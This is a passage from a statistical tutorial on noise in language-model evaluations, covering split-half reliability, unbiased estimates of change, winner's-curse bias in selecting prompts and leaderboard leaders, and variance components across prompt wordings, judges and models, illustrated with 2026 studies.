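Zhang and colleagues next asked whether a context has more effect on questions the model is unsure about. They measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the success rate without a context, and compared it with the squared change, which measures the size of an effect regardless of direction. Over all 1,690 questions, apparently using GPT-5.4 alone, the rank correlation was 0.66 when both measurements used all the samples and 0.21 when they used separate samples.

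Noise links a question's measured uncertainty to its measured change partly because both use the same baseline answers. If a question with an underlying success rate of 95% happens to be answered correctly all 20 times, its measured uncertainty is zero, and the same lucky answers also affect the measured change. Estimating the uncertainty from separate samples removes this link.

The second link remains even then. Questions in the middle of the range are noisier in every set of samples, so their measured changes are larger even if the contexts do nothing. With 20 samples per condition and no effect, the squared change for a question with latent rate p averages p(1 − p)/10, which is one tenth of the true uncertainty. Squared change and uncertainty will therefore correlate strongly without any real relationship.

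To remove it, Zhang and colleagues multiplied two separate estimates of the change instead of squaring one. Write each estimate as the true change plus an error:

d₁ = Δ + e₁
d₂ = Δ + e₂

If the errors average zero, squaring the first estimate gives

E[d₁²] = Δ² + Var(e₁)

so the result is too high by the variance of the error. Multiplying the two gives

E[d₁d₂] = Δ² + Δ·E[e₁] + Δ·E[e₂] + E[e₁e₂]

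The two middle terms are zero because the errors average zero. If the errors are independent, the last term equals E[e₁]·E[e₂], which is also zero, so only Δ² remains.

For a single question, this estimate is very imprecise. If the true change is zero, p is 0.5 and each half has ten samples per condition, the product has a standard deviation of 0.05, which is the square of a 22-percentage-point change. The product will also be negative about half the time, even though a squared change cannot be negative. The researcher should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias. The method works for correlations and averages over many questions, where these errors largely cancel.

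For this analysis, Zhang and colleagues divided the baseline answers into three sets, one for the uncertainty and one for each estimate of the change. They estimate that noise from such small sets limits the correlation to about 0.43. The observed correlation of 0.21 is about half of that limit, which suggests a moderate true relationship. Uncertainty was almost unrelated to the direction of the change, even though noise would have allowed a correlation of up to about 0.55. A model's uncertainty about a question therefore gives some indication of whether a context will affect the answer, but not of whether it will help or hurt.

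Part of the remaining relationship could come from the scale. The same change in a model's preferences moves a success rate of 50% much further than one of 99%. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on log-odds, a scale that stretches out the ends of the range, and again found 0.21. But a few samples cannot reveal changes near the ends on any scale. If a success rate falls from 99.99% to 99%, the log-odds change a lot, but nearly all small sets of samples will be entirely correct before and after. Questions with success rates near 0% or 100% may therefore look more stable than they are.

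### Do the halves share contexts?

Zhang and colleagues split the individual answers at random, ignoring which context preceded each one. Each context has two answers per question, and a random split puts them in different halves about 53% of the time, so about five of the ten contexts appear in both halves. A high split-half correlation shows that the average effect of these ten passages recurs in new samples, but not that ten new passages would affect the same questions.

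A researcher could test this with the existing data by assigning five contexts to each half and splitting the baseline answers as before. If the correlation stayed near 0.73, the vulnerability would depend on the question and the model rather than on particular strings of letters. A lower correlation would mean that the specific strings matter.

Random splitting also causes a small error in the opposite direction when the target is the average over these same ten contexts. If one half has both answers for a context that lowers the success rate, the other half has none, so the two estimates are not quite independent. If a question's success rate varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the product d₁d₂ will average about 0.002 too low, whereas a true change of 10 points corresponds to a product of 0.01. Giving each half one answer from every context would remove this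 error.

The closest evidence on new contexts comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.4 with other kinds of irrelevant text: random tokens, random webpages and earlier question-and-answer exchanges. The changes from different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. On MMLU-Pro, the changes from made-up words had a reliability of about 0.84, so noise can't account for most of the disagreement. The correlations may be inflated if the comparisons reused the same baseline answers. Which questions suffer seems to depend substantially on the kind of text, although changes from new passages of the same kind might correlate more strongly.

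A noise floor from repeated identical prompts can show whether irrelevant text changes answers, but not whether it changes them more than any other edit would. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence instead. They recommend using paraphrases as the baseline, which tests whether a particular edit matters more than an arbitrary one.

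Paraphrase studies need this second kind of baseline too. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that across 13 models, paraphrasing usually changed overall accuracy only modestly, while mismatches on single questions reached more than 23%. But a model that answers a question correctly half the time will produce a mismatch in half of all pairs of samples even if the wording stays the same. Comparing the mismatch rate for paraphrases with the rate for identical prompts shows how much of the mismatch the paraphrasing could have caused.

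### Five ratings of everyday norms

Split-half methods can also work with very few samples, though less safely. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find everyday behaviour. Each model rated each of 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party, five times per society on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers compared the average ratings with a survey of more than 25,000 people.

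For each scenario, they correlated a model's ratings with the survey results across societies. The average correlations were low, between 0.23 and 0.33, and noise in the ratings could have lowered them. To measure this noise, they averaged the first two ratings and the next two, and correlated these averages across societies. They left out the fifth rating to keep the halves equal, then used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of all five ratings together.

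| Model | Correlation with survey | Reliability of five ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

The correction also accounts for sampling noise in the survey. It raises GPT-5.4's correlation to about the same level as GPT-5's, but all four correlations remain low. Claude Opus 4.6 has the most repeatable ratings and the lowest corrected correlation, so its errors are mostly stable. Five ratings can be split into two pairs, with one left out, in 15 ways. Averaging over all 15 would have used every rating and made the result less dependent on one arbitrary split.

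The correction fails when the estimated reliability is zero or negative, so Eriksson and colleagues had to drop three scenarios for GPT-5 and one each for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept all 150. In some of the dropped scenarios, the two halves did not correlate positively, and in others the model gave every society the same rating. Identical ratings are perfectly repeatable, but their reliability cannot be calculated. They are also extreme examples of the study's main finding, that models make societies look too alike, so dropping them could make the models look better than they are. The effect on the averages is probably small, because no model lost more than three of its 150 scenarios.

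Scenarios with a reliability just above zero may be a bigger problem because they stay in the average, and a few of them can distort it. For example, if a scenario has an observed correlation of 0.15 and an estimated reliability of 0.05, and the survey has a typical reliability of 0.81, the correction raises the correlation to about 0.75.

Eriksson and colleagues also compared how much the ratings varied between societies. For the average scenario, the standard deviation of the models' ratings was 43–49% of the survey's. Noise inflates the survey's standard deviation, so they split the respondents in half and used the covariance between the halves, which keeps only the variation that both share. The covariance removes noise for the same reason as the product d₁d₂. This correction raised the models' percentage to 47–54%.

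The published figures correct for noise only on the survey's side of this ratio, but noise also inflates the variation in the models' ratings. With a reliability of 0.59, GPT-5.4's true standard deviation would be about 77% of the measured one, which would lower its corrected share from 47% to roughly 36%. The models therefore probably understate cultural differences by more than the published figures suggest.

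## Re-testing selected winners on held-out data

When a researcher picks the highest-scoring of several prompts, models or programs, the winner's score is biased upwards, even if each individual score is unbiased. Suppose four prompts each have a true accuracy of 60% on some type of question, and a researcher tests each one on 16 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the four scores will average about 73%, which overstates the chosen prompt's accuracy by about 13 points on average. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse.

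In the last two sections, the noise came from sampling different answers to the same questions. Here much of it comes from which questions the researcher happened to draw. If the latent rate on question i is pᵢ, and the researcher samples n questions r times each, the average score has an error variance of

Var(pᵢ)/n + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(nr)

The first term comes from the draw of questions and the second from the sampled answers. Extra rollouts shrink only the second, which is why even unlimited runs could do little to reduce the error in the benchmark scores that Zhou and colleagues studied. If a prompt always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, the second term is zero, and the standard error of a 16-question score stays at 12 points however often the researcher reruns those questions. Splitting the rollouts in half would not expose this error, because both halves use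 the same questions. A re-test of a selected winner therefore needs new questions as well as new samples.

### How much of a winner's lead is luck?

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied software that improves itself by proposing changes and keeping those that score better. In each round, or generation, a language model writes K new versions of the current instruction. The software scores these candidates and the current instruction on the same n questions, the selection set. Hu and Tang write the measured gain of candidate k over the current instruction as

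measured gain = Δₖ + c + ηₖ

Here Δₖ is the true gain, which varies between candidates with mean μ and standard deviation s. The error c is the same for all candidates, because the software compares each of them with the current instruction on the same questions. If the current instruction scored well by chance on those questions, every candidate will look worse than it is. The error ηₖ is separate for each candidate and has standard deviation e. Hu and Tang assume all three are normally distributed and independent.

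The shared error moves all the candidates up or down together, so it can't change which one wins. The ranking depends on the true gains and the separate errors, which have a combined standard deviation of σ = √(s² + e²). On average, the best of K candidates will score κσ above the average candidate, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four. Only part of that lead is real, and the real share is

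h² = s²/(s² + e²)

This shrinkage factor is the reliability from the Beta(12,12) example, applied to differences between candidates. The expected overstatement is the rest of the lead, (1 − h²)κσ, if the selection set is fresh and c averages zero.

Suppose s is 6 points, and testing on 16 questions gives a separate error, e, of 8 points. Then σ is 10 points and h² is 0.36. The best of four candidates will lead the average candidate by 10.3 points on the selection set but by 3.7 points on new questions. With 256 questions, e falls to 2 points and h² rises to 0.90, so luck accounts for less than one point of a 6.5-point lead.

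A candidate that beats the others may still be no better than the original. If the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 8 points, the winner in the 16-question example will, on average, appear to gain 2.3 points but actually lose 4.3.

Keeping only changes that appear to help adds more bias, because chance also affects which changes pass. Suppose a candidate truly lowers the score by 5 points and its measured gain has a standard error of 5. It will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement will overstate its effect by an average of 7.6 points. With no shared error, the best rule for a single decision is to accept a candidate only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², which is about 14 points in the 16-question example.

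### Instructions that a model rewrote for itself

For most of their experiments, Hu and Tang used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, both to answer the questions and to write the new instructions. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Each run began with a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each generation, the model was given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and it wrote four rewrites. The software kept the best rewrite if it beat the current instruction on the selection set, which stayed the same throughout the run. The models answered at temperature zero, so nearly all the noise came from the choice of questions.

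Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 held-out questions per task, and in some runs did so for every candidate. The first rewrite often helped, at least on TREC. After that, only 4–39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. These conditions were therefore close to the worst case for a winner's curse described above.

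To measure how much of a winner's lead survives, they split the held-out questions into a small selection set and a remainder, picked each generation's best candidate on the selection set, and measured it again on the remainder. With 16 selection questions, the winners kept only 1–51% of their measured lead over their generation's average, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the formula's prediction of the fraction kept was off by 0.064 on average. The error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution with the actual distribution of effects, which in some settings had a heavy tail of very bad rewrites.

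The software can estimate h² from its own records. It calculates e from the disagreements between candidates on single questions, then subtracts e² from the variance of the measured gains to get s². With 16 questions, multiplying each winner's lead by the estimated h² brought the average lead within 0.6 points of its held-out value, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage. The correction works well for averages but is unreliable for any particular winner, because an estimate of h² from a single run had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

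Hu and Tang then ran a pre-registered study with new held-out questions and eight runs per condition. They took the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. They disclose that they wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the study started, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for the rule that accepts any apparent improvement.

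| Model and task | True gain, 16 questions | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 questions | True gain, 256 questions | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The gap was statistically significantly smaller with 256 questions in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). Over the 16-question runs on Banking77, the selection score rose steadily by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell slightly.

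More questions did not always produce a better instruction. True gains were clearly larger with 256 questions on TREC but not on GSM8K. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a published program that evolves prompts. With 16 validation questions, its validation scores showed gains of 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, while the true gains were 19.2 and 1.2. With 256 questions, the validation gains nearly matched the true gains, but the true gains were no larger than before, even on TREC. Scoring each prompt on fewer questions had let GEPA try many more prompts with the same compute. A small selection set can therefore be good enough for finding a prompt even when its scores are useless for reporting how much the prompt helps. GEPA's published gains are not affected by this problem, since its developers report accuracy on separate test sets.

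### Why reuse spends a held-out set

A held-out set gives unbiased scores only until someone uses it to make a choice. Suppose a researcher has ten finished instructions, all with a true accuracy of 70%, tests each on the same 64 unused questions, and publishes the best. Each score has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the best score will average about 79% if the errors are independent. Scoring the published instruction on those questions again will mostly repeat the same lucky answers. The researcher would have the same problem after tuning one instruction until its score on those questions looked good.

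*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier theory showing that repeatedly using the same validation data can invalidate its statistical guarantees unless the procedure limits how much information leaks back into the search. Hu and Tang tracked this effect in their runs by measuring how far the current instruction's selection score exceeded its held-out accuracy, after adjusting for how easy the selection set was for the starting instruction. With 16 questions, the excess grew from an average of 7.6 points in the first three generations to 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 after that.

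The formula above doesn't cover this accumulation because it assumes a fresh selection set. For changes accepted in the first generation with 16 questions, it predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points and the actual average was 9.1, although predictions for single settings were off by up to six points. Later changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points, about half of what would be expected with a fresh set. This is probably because the current instruction already has a lucky score on those questions, so a new candidate has to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It makes each later step less misleading, but the total still includes the luck from earlier steps.

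Drawing new questions for every generation avoids lock-in, but it did not help in the one setting tested. The software accepted twice as many rewrites, and the true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three runs. Most rewrites were harmful, and one plausible explanation for the smaller gain is that the inflated score had been blocking them.

A remedy that needs fewer evaluations is to leave the search unchanged and reserve some questions for a final test. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the near-final one on 64 questions not used in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-question search uses, and removed the average bias of 10.8 points. The typical (root-mean-square) error of a run's estimated gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average true gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, so 64 questions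 are still too few to show whether a particular run improved the instruction.

| Estimate of a run's gain after a 16-question search | Average bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection set | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection score after shrinkage | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 unused questions | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

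Shrinkage looks almost unbiased in the table only because its errors cancel between tasks. Within single settings, its bias ranged from −8.5 to 5.8 points. Shrinkage corrects for errors that are separate for each candidate, but not for luck that builds up on a reused set, which shifts all the candidates together.

An unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one. When the search used 256 questions, the selection score had a bias of 1.8 points and a typical error of 4.7 points. A re-test on 64 unused questions had no bias but a typical error of 6.7 points, because it used only a quarter as many questions.

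### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Hu and Tang tried several stricter tests to reduce the number of bad changes accepted by luck. Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half. A Bayesian rule takes μ and s from an earlier pilot run and accepts the candidate with the highest expected true gain, provided that its expected and measured gains are both positive. They also tried McNemar's test, a standard significance test for comparing two sets of answers to the same questions.

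None of them did better over a whole run than accepting every apparent improvement. With 16 questions, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower on average (standard error 1.2), and the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points lower (standard error 1.1). These differences could be due to chance, but either rule is unlikely to help by more than about one point on average. McNemar's test was so strict that it accepted only three changes in 32 runs, and it missed 7 to 12 points of true gain on TREC.

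Select-then-confirm did not help, apparently because it missed about 24 good changes while avoiding 14 harmful ones. In 32 runs it accepted 31 changes, of which 5 were harmful on the held-out questions. Accepting every apparent improvement let in 69 changes, of which 19 were harmful. The final scores under select-then-confirm were also untrustworthy, still exceeding held-out accuracy by 10 to 18 points. The confirming questions came from the same 16 in every generation, so the software was selecting on them too.

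The Bayesian rule did do better on isolated decisions with fresh questions. At 16 questions, accepting any apparent improvement lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. About 59% of the changes it accepted were still harmful, almost the same share as without it. On a reused set, the current instruction's inflated score may already reduce the number of changes accepted in the same way.

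### Correcting a score without new questions

Two recent methods estimate what a winner would score on new questions by resampling the existing ones. SIREN, from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, is for prompts found by automatic search. Once the search has produced a fixed shortlist, SIREN takes a pool of questions that the search did not use and randomly splits it in half ten times. For each split, it uses one half to weight the shortlisted prompts, giving higher-scoring prompts more weight, and the other half to measure their weighted average accuracy. It then averages the ten results and calculates a confidence interval without repeating the search.

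The tests covered eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, with shortlists of six or ten prompts and more than 1,100 questions per subject. The best prompt's score on the whole pool was 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value, depending on the subject and search method. Most of that gap comes from how SIREN weights the prompts rather than from luck. SIREN weights each prompt in proportion to exp(score), with scores between 0 and 1, so a prompt with 35% accuracy gets only about 10% more weight than one with 25%. SIREN therefore estimates something close to the average accuracy of the shortlist, which the best prompt should exceed.

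Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared each method's estimate with the fresh-data performance of its own rule and found almost identical errors, 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. With so many questions and so few prompts, luck inflated the winner's score very little. SIREN's soft weights did give more reliable confidence intervals in simulations with two prompts of nearly equal quality. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 93.7–96.0% of the time, while intervals based on picking the single best prompt did so as little as 89.8% of the time. But SIREN's intervals describe the performance of picking a prompt from the shortlist almost at random, and most people deploy the winner. The guarantees also assume a fixed shortlist, so they don't cover a search that keeps generating new prompts in response to the scores.

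Leaderboards select among models in the same way. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much 14 leaderboards overstate the leader's score. The method draws a smaller random sample of m tasks, with replacement, from a benchmark's N tasks. It then ranks all the models again and records how far the new leader's score on the sample exceeds that model's score on the full set. It averages this excess over thousands of samples and multiplies by √(m/N), because scores on the full benchmark are less noisy than scores on the smaller samples. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, and each sample had 268. The two leaders among its 173 entries were tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowered them to 78.3%.

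The method draws fewer tasks than the benchmark contains because truly equal models still differ slightly in their observed scores. A smaller sample adds enough noise to outweigh these chance differences, so equal models change places in the ranking as they would on a new benchmark. The proof assumes that tasks are drawn independently, the set of models is fixed, and the models fall into groups of exact equals with clear gaps between groups. It also requires the number of tasks drawn, m, to become a vanishing fraction of the benchmark's size, N, as the benchmark grows. Drawing 268 of 500 tasks only loosely approximates this condition, so the method's practical tests matter more than the proof.

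The estimated overstatement ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50. It exceeded one point on seven of the 14 leaderboards. Xu and colleagues also note that the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and that seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated overstatement in the current leaders' scores. Those seven increases may still reflect real improvements, because the previous record was also a winner's score, and much of the overstatement would cancel when one record is subtracted from the next.

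They checked the correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and measuring them on the other half. The correction reduced the leader's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where the true accuracies were known, it reduced the leader's average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error of a single leader's score fell less, from 1.97 to 1.55. All these figures hold the models' published answers fixed, so they exclude the noise from sampling new answers.

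### When a fresh re-test is better

A fresh re-test doesn't require these assumptions about ties, shortlists or the number of candidates, but its result is noisy. For a model with 78% accuracy, the standard error would be 1.9 points on 500 new tasks and about 4 points on 100. In the SWE-bench simulations, the corrected score was slightly more accurate than a re-test on 500 new tasks would have been, and it required no new tasks. The correction is a reasonable choice for a large benchmark that nobody has tuned against.

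Correcting the score with a formula is a poor choice after a long search on a small set. When Hu and Tang applied their formula to GEPA's records, the overstatement, where it was large, was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicted. GEPA had been selecting on the same validation questions throughout the search, and the formula accounts only for a single choice among finished candidates. Xu and colleagues also warn that their correction does not cover developers who adapt their submissions to a benchmark.

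Confirming a smaller gain takes a larger re-test. Scoring the old and new versions on the same questions reduces noise, because only the questions on which their scores differ contribute to it. If the scores differ on a fifth of the questions, the standard error for a small gain is 5.6 points with 64 new questions and 2.2 points with 400. Even with 400 questions, the re-test would usually fail to detect a true improvement of two or three points.

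## Repeating the measurement under changed conditions

Splitting the rollouts in half, or re-testing a winner on new questions, normally keeps the same prompt wording, model version and grader. Suppose a model refuses a harmless question because of one phrase in the prompt. It will refuse about as often in the second half of the samples, so the split-half correlation will be high, even though a user who phrased the request differently might get an answer. These methods therefore test stability only in the narrow sense, and a researcher has to change the conditions to test it in the broad sense.

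The same problem affects graders. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) considers a deterministic judge model, whose scores depend only on the response and the wording of the scoring instruction. Repeating the scoring with the same instruction gives a reliability of 1.000, even if a different wording would change the scores substantially. The proposed remedy is to score the same 210 responses under three paraphrases of the instruction. In simulations, this design correctly estimated the effect of wording on average, even for a deterministic judge, although any single estimate from three paraphrases is imprecise.

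### Crossed designs and variance components

A crossed design measures every item under every condition, for example every question in every wording, with several samples of each combination. The researcher can then divide the variance of the results into components, one for each source. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends the idea of reliability in this way. For questions and wordings, the model is

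result of one sample = overall mean + question effect + wording effect + question-by-wording effect + sampling error

The wording effect raises or lowers the rate equally on all questions. The question-by-wording effect is the remaining influence of wording, which varies by question. For example, a more formal wording might reduce refusals on one question and increase them on another.

Suppose a model refuses about a third of requests. The question effects have a variance of 0.010, the question-by-wording effects also have a variance of 0.010, and a single sample has a sampling variance of 0.20. With W wordings and R samples of each, the reliability of a question's average rate across wordings is

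reliability = Var(question) / [Var(question) + Var(question × wording)/W + Var(sampling)/(W × R)]

With 200 samples of one wording, the reliability across wordings is 0.010/(0.010 + 0.010 + 0.001), or 0.48. A split-half test would give 0.020/0.021, or about 0.95, because both halves contain the same question-by-wording effects, which therefore count as true differences. Dividing the same 200 samples evenly among ten wordings raises the reliability across wordings to 0.83.

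| Wordings × samples of each | Reliability if the wordings stay the same | Reliability across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 200 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 2 × 100 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 10 × 20 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 40 × 5 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Even unlimited samples of a single wording could not raise its reliability across wordings above 0.50.

The components are easy to estimate from covariances across questions. Two halves of the samples for the same wording have an expected covariance of 0.020, while samples for two different wordings have an expected covariance of 0.010. The difference is the question-by-wording variance. Estimating it requires at least two samples for each combination of question and wording. With only one, the design "cannot compute its own noise floor", as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out for benchmarks scored by a language model. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability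 in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one sample per prompt can mistake sampling variation for an effect of the prompt.

The wording effect is missing from the formula because it doesn't change the order of the questions, but it does matter for labels that depend on a threshold. If one wording raises every refusal rate by ten percentage points, more questions will count as "usually refused", even though their ranking is the same. For such labels, the researcher should add Var(wording)/W to the denominator.

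*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2025) offers software for a simpler version of this check. The software automatically rewords a prompt and measures agreement both between runs of the same prompt and between different prompts.

### When differences between questions are noise

The researcher in the refusal example wants to measure differences between questions, but these differences are a source of error in a benchmark's overall score, because another set of questions would give a different average. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated the components of this error for several benchmarks.

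On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three judge models scored 141 responses under five wordings of the instructions, eight times each. The choice of judges contributed 43.8% of the variance of the overall score. Differences between responses in the same hazard category contributed 20.8%, differences between judges' scores on particular responses contributed 16.7%, and differences in how the wordings affected each judge contributed 12.4%. Repeat noise contributed less than 0.5%, partly because the design averaged over so many repeats. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, which needs no judge, the questions themselves contributed about 80% of the variance, and everything related to the prompt contributed only 2.7%.

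Messing then used the AILuminate components to predict the error of other designs. Compared with one judge, one wording and no repeats, using three judges and three wordings would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design costs 120 times as much and would reduce it by only another 5%.

Ignoring these components makes confidence intervals less trustworthy as the data grow. Messing used matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, to test whether intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over three judges and five wordings. With 100 matches, the 95% intervals had reasonable coverage, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time. More matches narrow the interval around the average for the one judge and wording used, which can differ from the average over all of them.

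### More samples or more questions?

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to a question, from data noise, which comes from the draw of questions. These are the two terms in the earlier formula for the error of an average score. Wang measured both for the difference between two models on the same questions. Let D be the variance of the true difference across questions and P the variance from sampling one answer from each model. With n questions and r samples per question from each model, the difference in average scores has an error variance of

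(D + P/r)/n

As in Cacioli's comparison of model versions, subtracting one score from the other removes much of the variation between questions but none of the prediction noise. On MATH500, where Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the standard error from prediction noise was typically about twice that from data noise. For two training runs from the same starting point, tested on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about six to one.

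This helps to explain why repeated sampling can help Wang's comparisons so much, even though Zhou and colleagues found that it did little for benchmark scores. Zhou and colleagues measured single models, whose scores keep all the data noise. They also used a temperature of 0.3, and temperature can affect which kind of noise dominates. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same.

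If new questions take no effort to obtain, using a fixed number of samples on new questions always reduces error more than sampling the same questions again. At the MATH500 ratio, where P is about 4D, the error variance for n questions with one sample each is 5D/n. Doubling the questions reduces it to 2.5D/n, and doubling the samples per question reduces it to 3D/n. At the SWE-bench ratio, where P is about 36D, the two figures are 18.5D/n and 19D/n, so a second sample is almost as useful as a new question.

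More samples per question are the better choice when good questions are expensive or have run out. If writing a question costs as much as c samples, the best number of samples per question is

r = √(cP/D)

With P = 4D and a question that costs as much as 100 samples, this gives 20. For the SWE-bench comparison, which uses a fixed set of 500 tasks, 36 samples per task would reduce the standard error to about a quarter of its single-sample value.

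But extra samples of one wording cannot reduce question-by-wording variance, and if the wording never changed, Wang's method would count that variance as data noise. In Messing's tests on MMLU, the standard approach of using every call on a new question stopped improving once the questions ran out. Adding wordings kept reducing the error, which fell to about half that of the standard approach at the larger call budgets.

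### How one language can change the result

Variance shares depend on which conditions the researcher includes. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, analysed 12,933 answers covering 20 brands, eight languages, three AI services and 15 prompts. An automated classifier gave each answer a sentiment score between −1 and 1, where 0 is neutral.

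| Source | Share of variance, all languages | Share without English |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Query language | 26.5% | 5.1% |
| AI service | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Prompt | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Residual | 69.3% | 91.3% |

The analysis has no interaction terms, so the residual includes every interaction, such as a brand that does badly in only one language, as well as resampling noise. The prompt share reflects differences between tasks, not the effect of paraphrasing. Even the three prompts that Żatuchin repeated five times ask for different things, namely a description, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a recommendation. An earlier version of the paper used those three prompts to work out how to divide a budget among repeats, prompts, services and languages, but Żatuchin has since withdrawn that analysis.

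The large language share depends on English. The classifier rated 36% of the English answers as negative, compared with 0.7% of the others. The share stays between 26.8% and 28.0% when any one of the other languages is left out. English is also the only one of the eight languages in the classifier's documented sentiment training data, so the difference could come from the classifier as much as from the answers. A second grader could have helped separate these two explanations.

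Without English, the brand share rises because the brand variance falls by 47% while the total variance falls by 65%. Researchers who compare designs should therefore report the variances as well as the percentage shares.

### Changing the model that assigns the labels

Economists who study how AI affects employment often ask a language model to rate how exposed each occupation's tasks are to AI. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) applied the most widely used scoring rules to identical tasks with three frontier models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%.

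The choice of model also changed the economic results. Yin and colleagues used the scores in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how outcomes change over time for more and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the largest estimated effect was 2.4 times the smallest. For counties, the estimate ranged from significantly negative to positive but not significant, depending on the model. A researcher who used only one model could have rerun it many times, found consistent scores and never learned that another model would reverse the sign of the county estimate.

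*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) divided this kind of disagreement into components. Seven models from different companies scored the question-and-answer sections of 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, and 33.4% came from some models giving higher scores than others overall. The other 32.2% came from differences in how the models scored particular transcripts, beyond these overall differences, and includes any noise between runs that remained at temperature zero.

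These averages can be used like the components in the refusal example, with models in place of wordings. For ranking transcripts, a single model has a reliability of 34.4/(34.4 + 32.2), or 0.52, the same as the average rank correlation Boustanifar and Mansouri found between pairs of models. Averaging seven models would raise the reliability to 0.88. If the level of the scores matters as well, overall differences between models also count as error, and the reliability of the seven-model average is 0.79. When the 13 measures are taken separately, the reliability of that average reached 0.80 on ten of them for rankings but on only five for levels.

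Agreement varied widely around these averages. Differences between transcripts that the models agreed on made up 74% of the variance for sentiment but only 13% for integrity. The lowest figure, 4%, came from a measure with an explicit rule, which was to count specific words, such as names and dates, and divide by the length of the text. Vague definitions are therefore not the only cause of disagreement. Language models may be bad at counting words in transcripts that average about 3,900 words.

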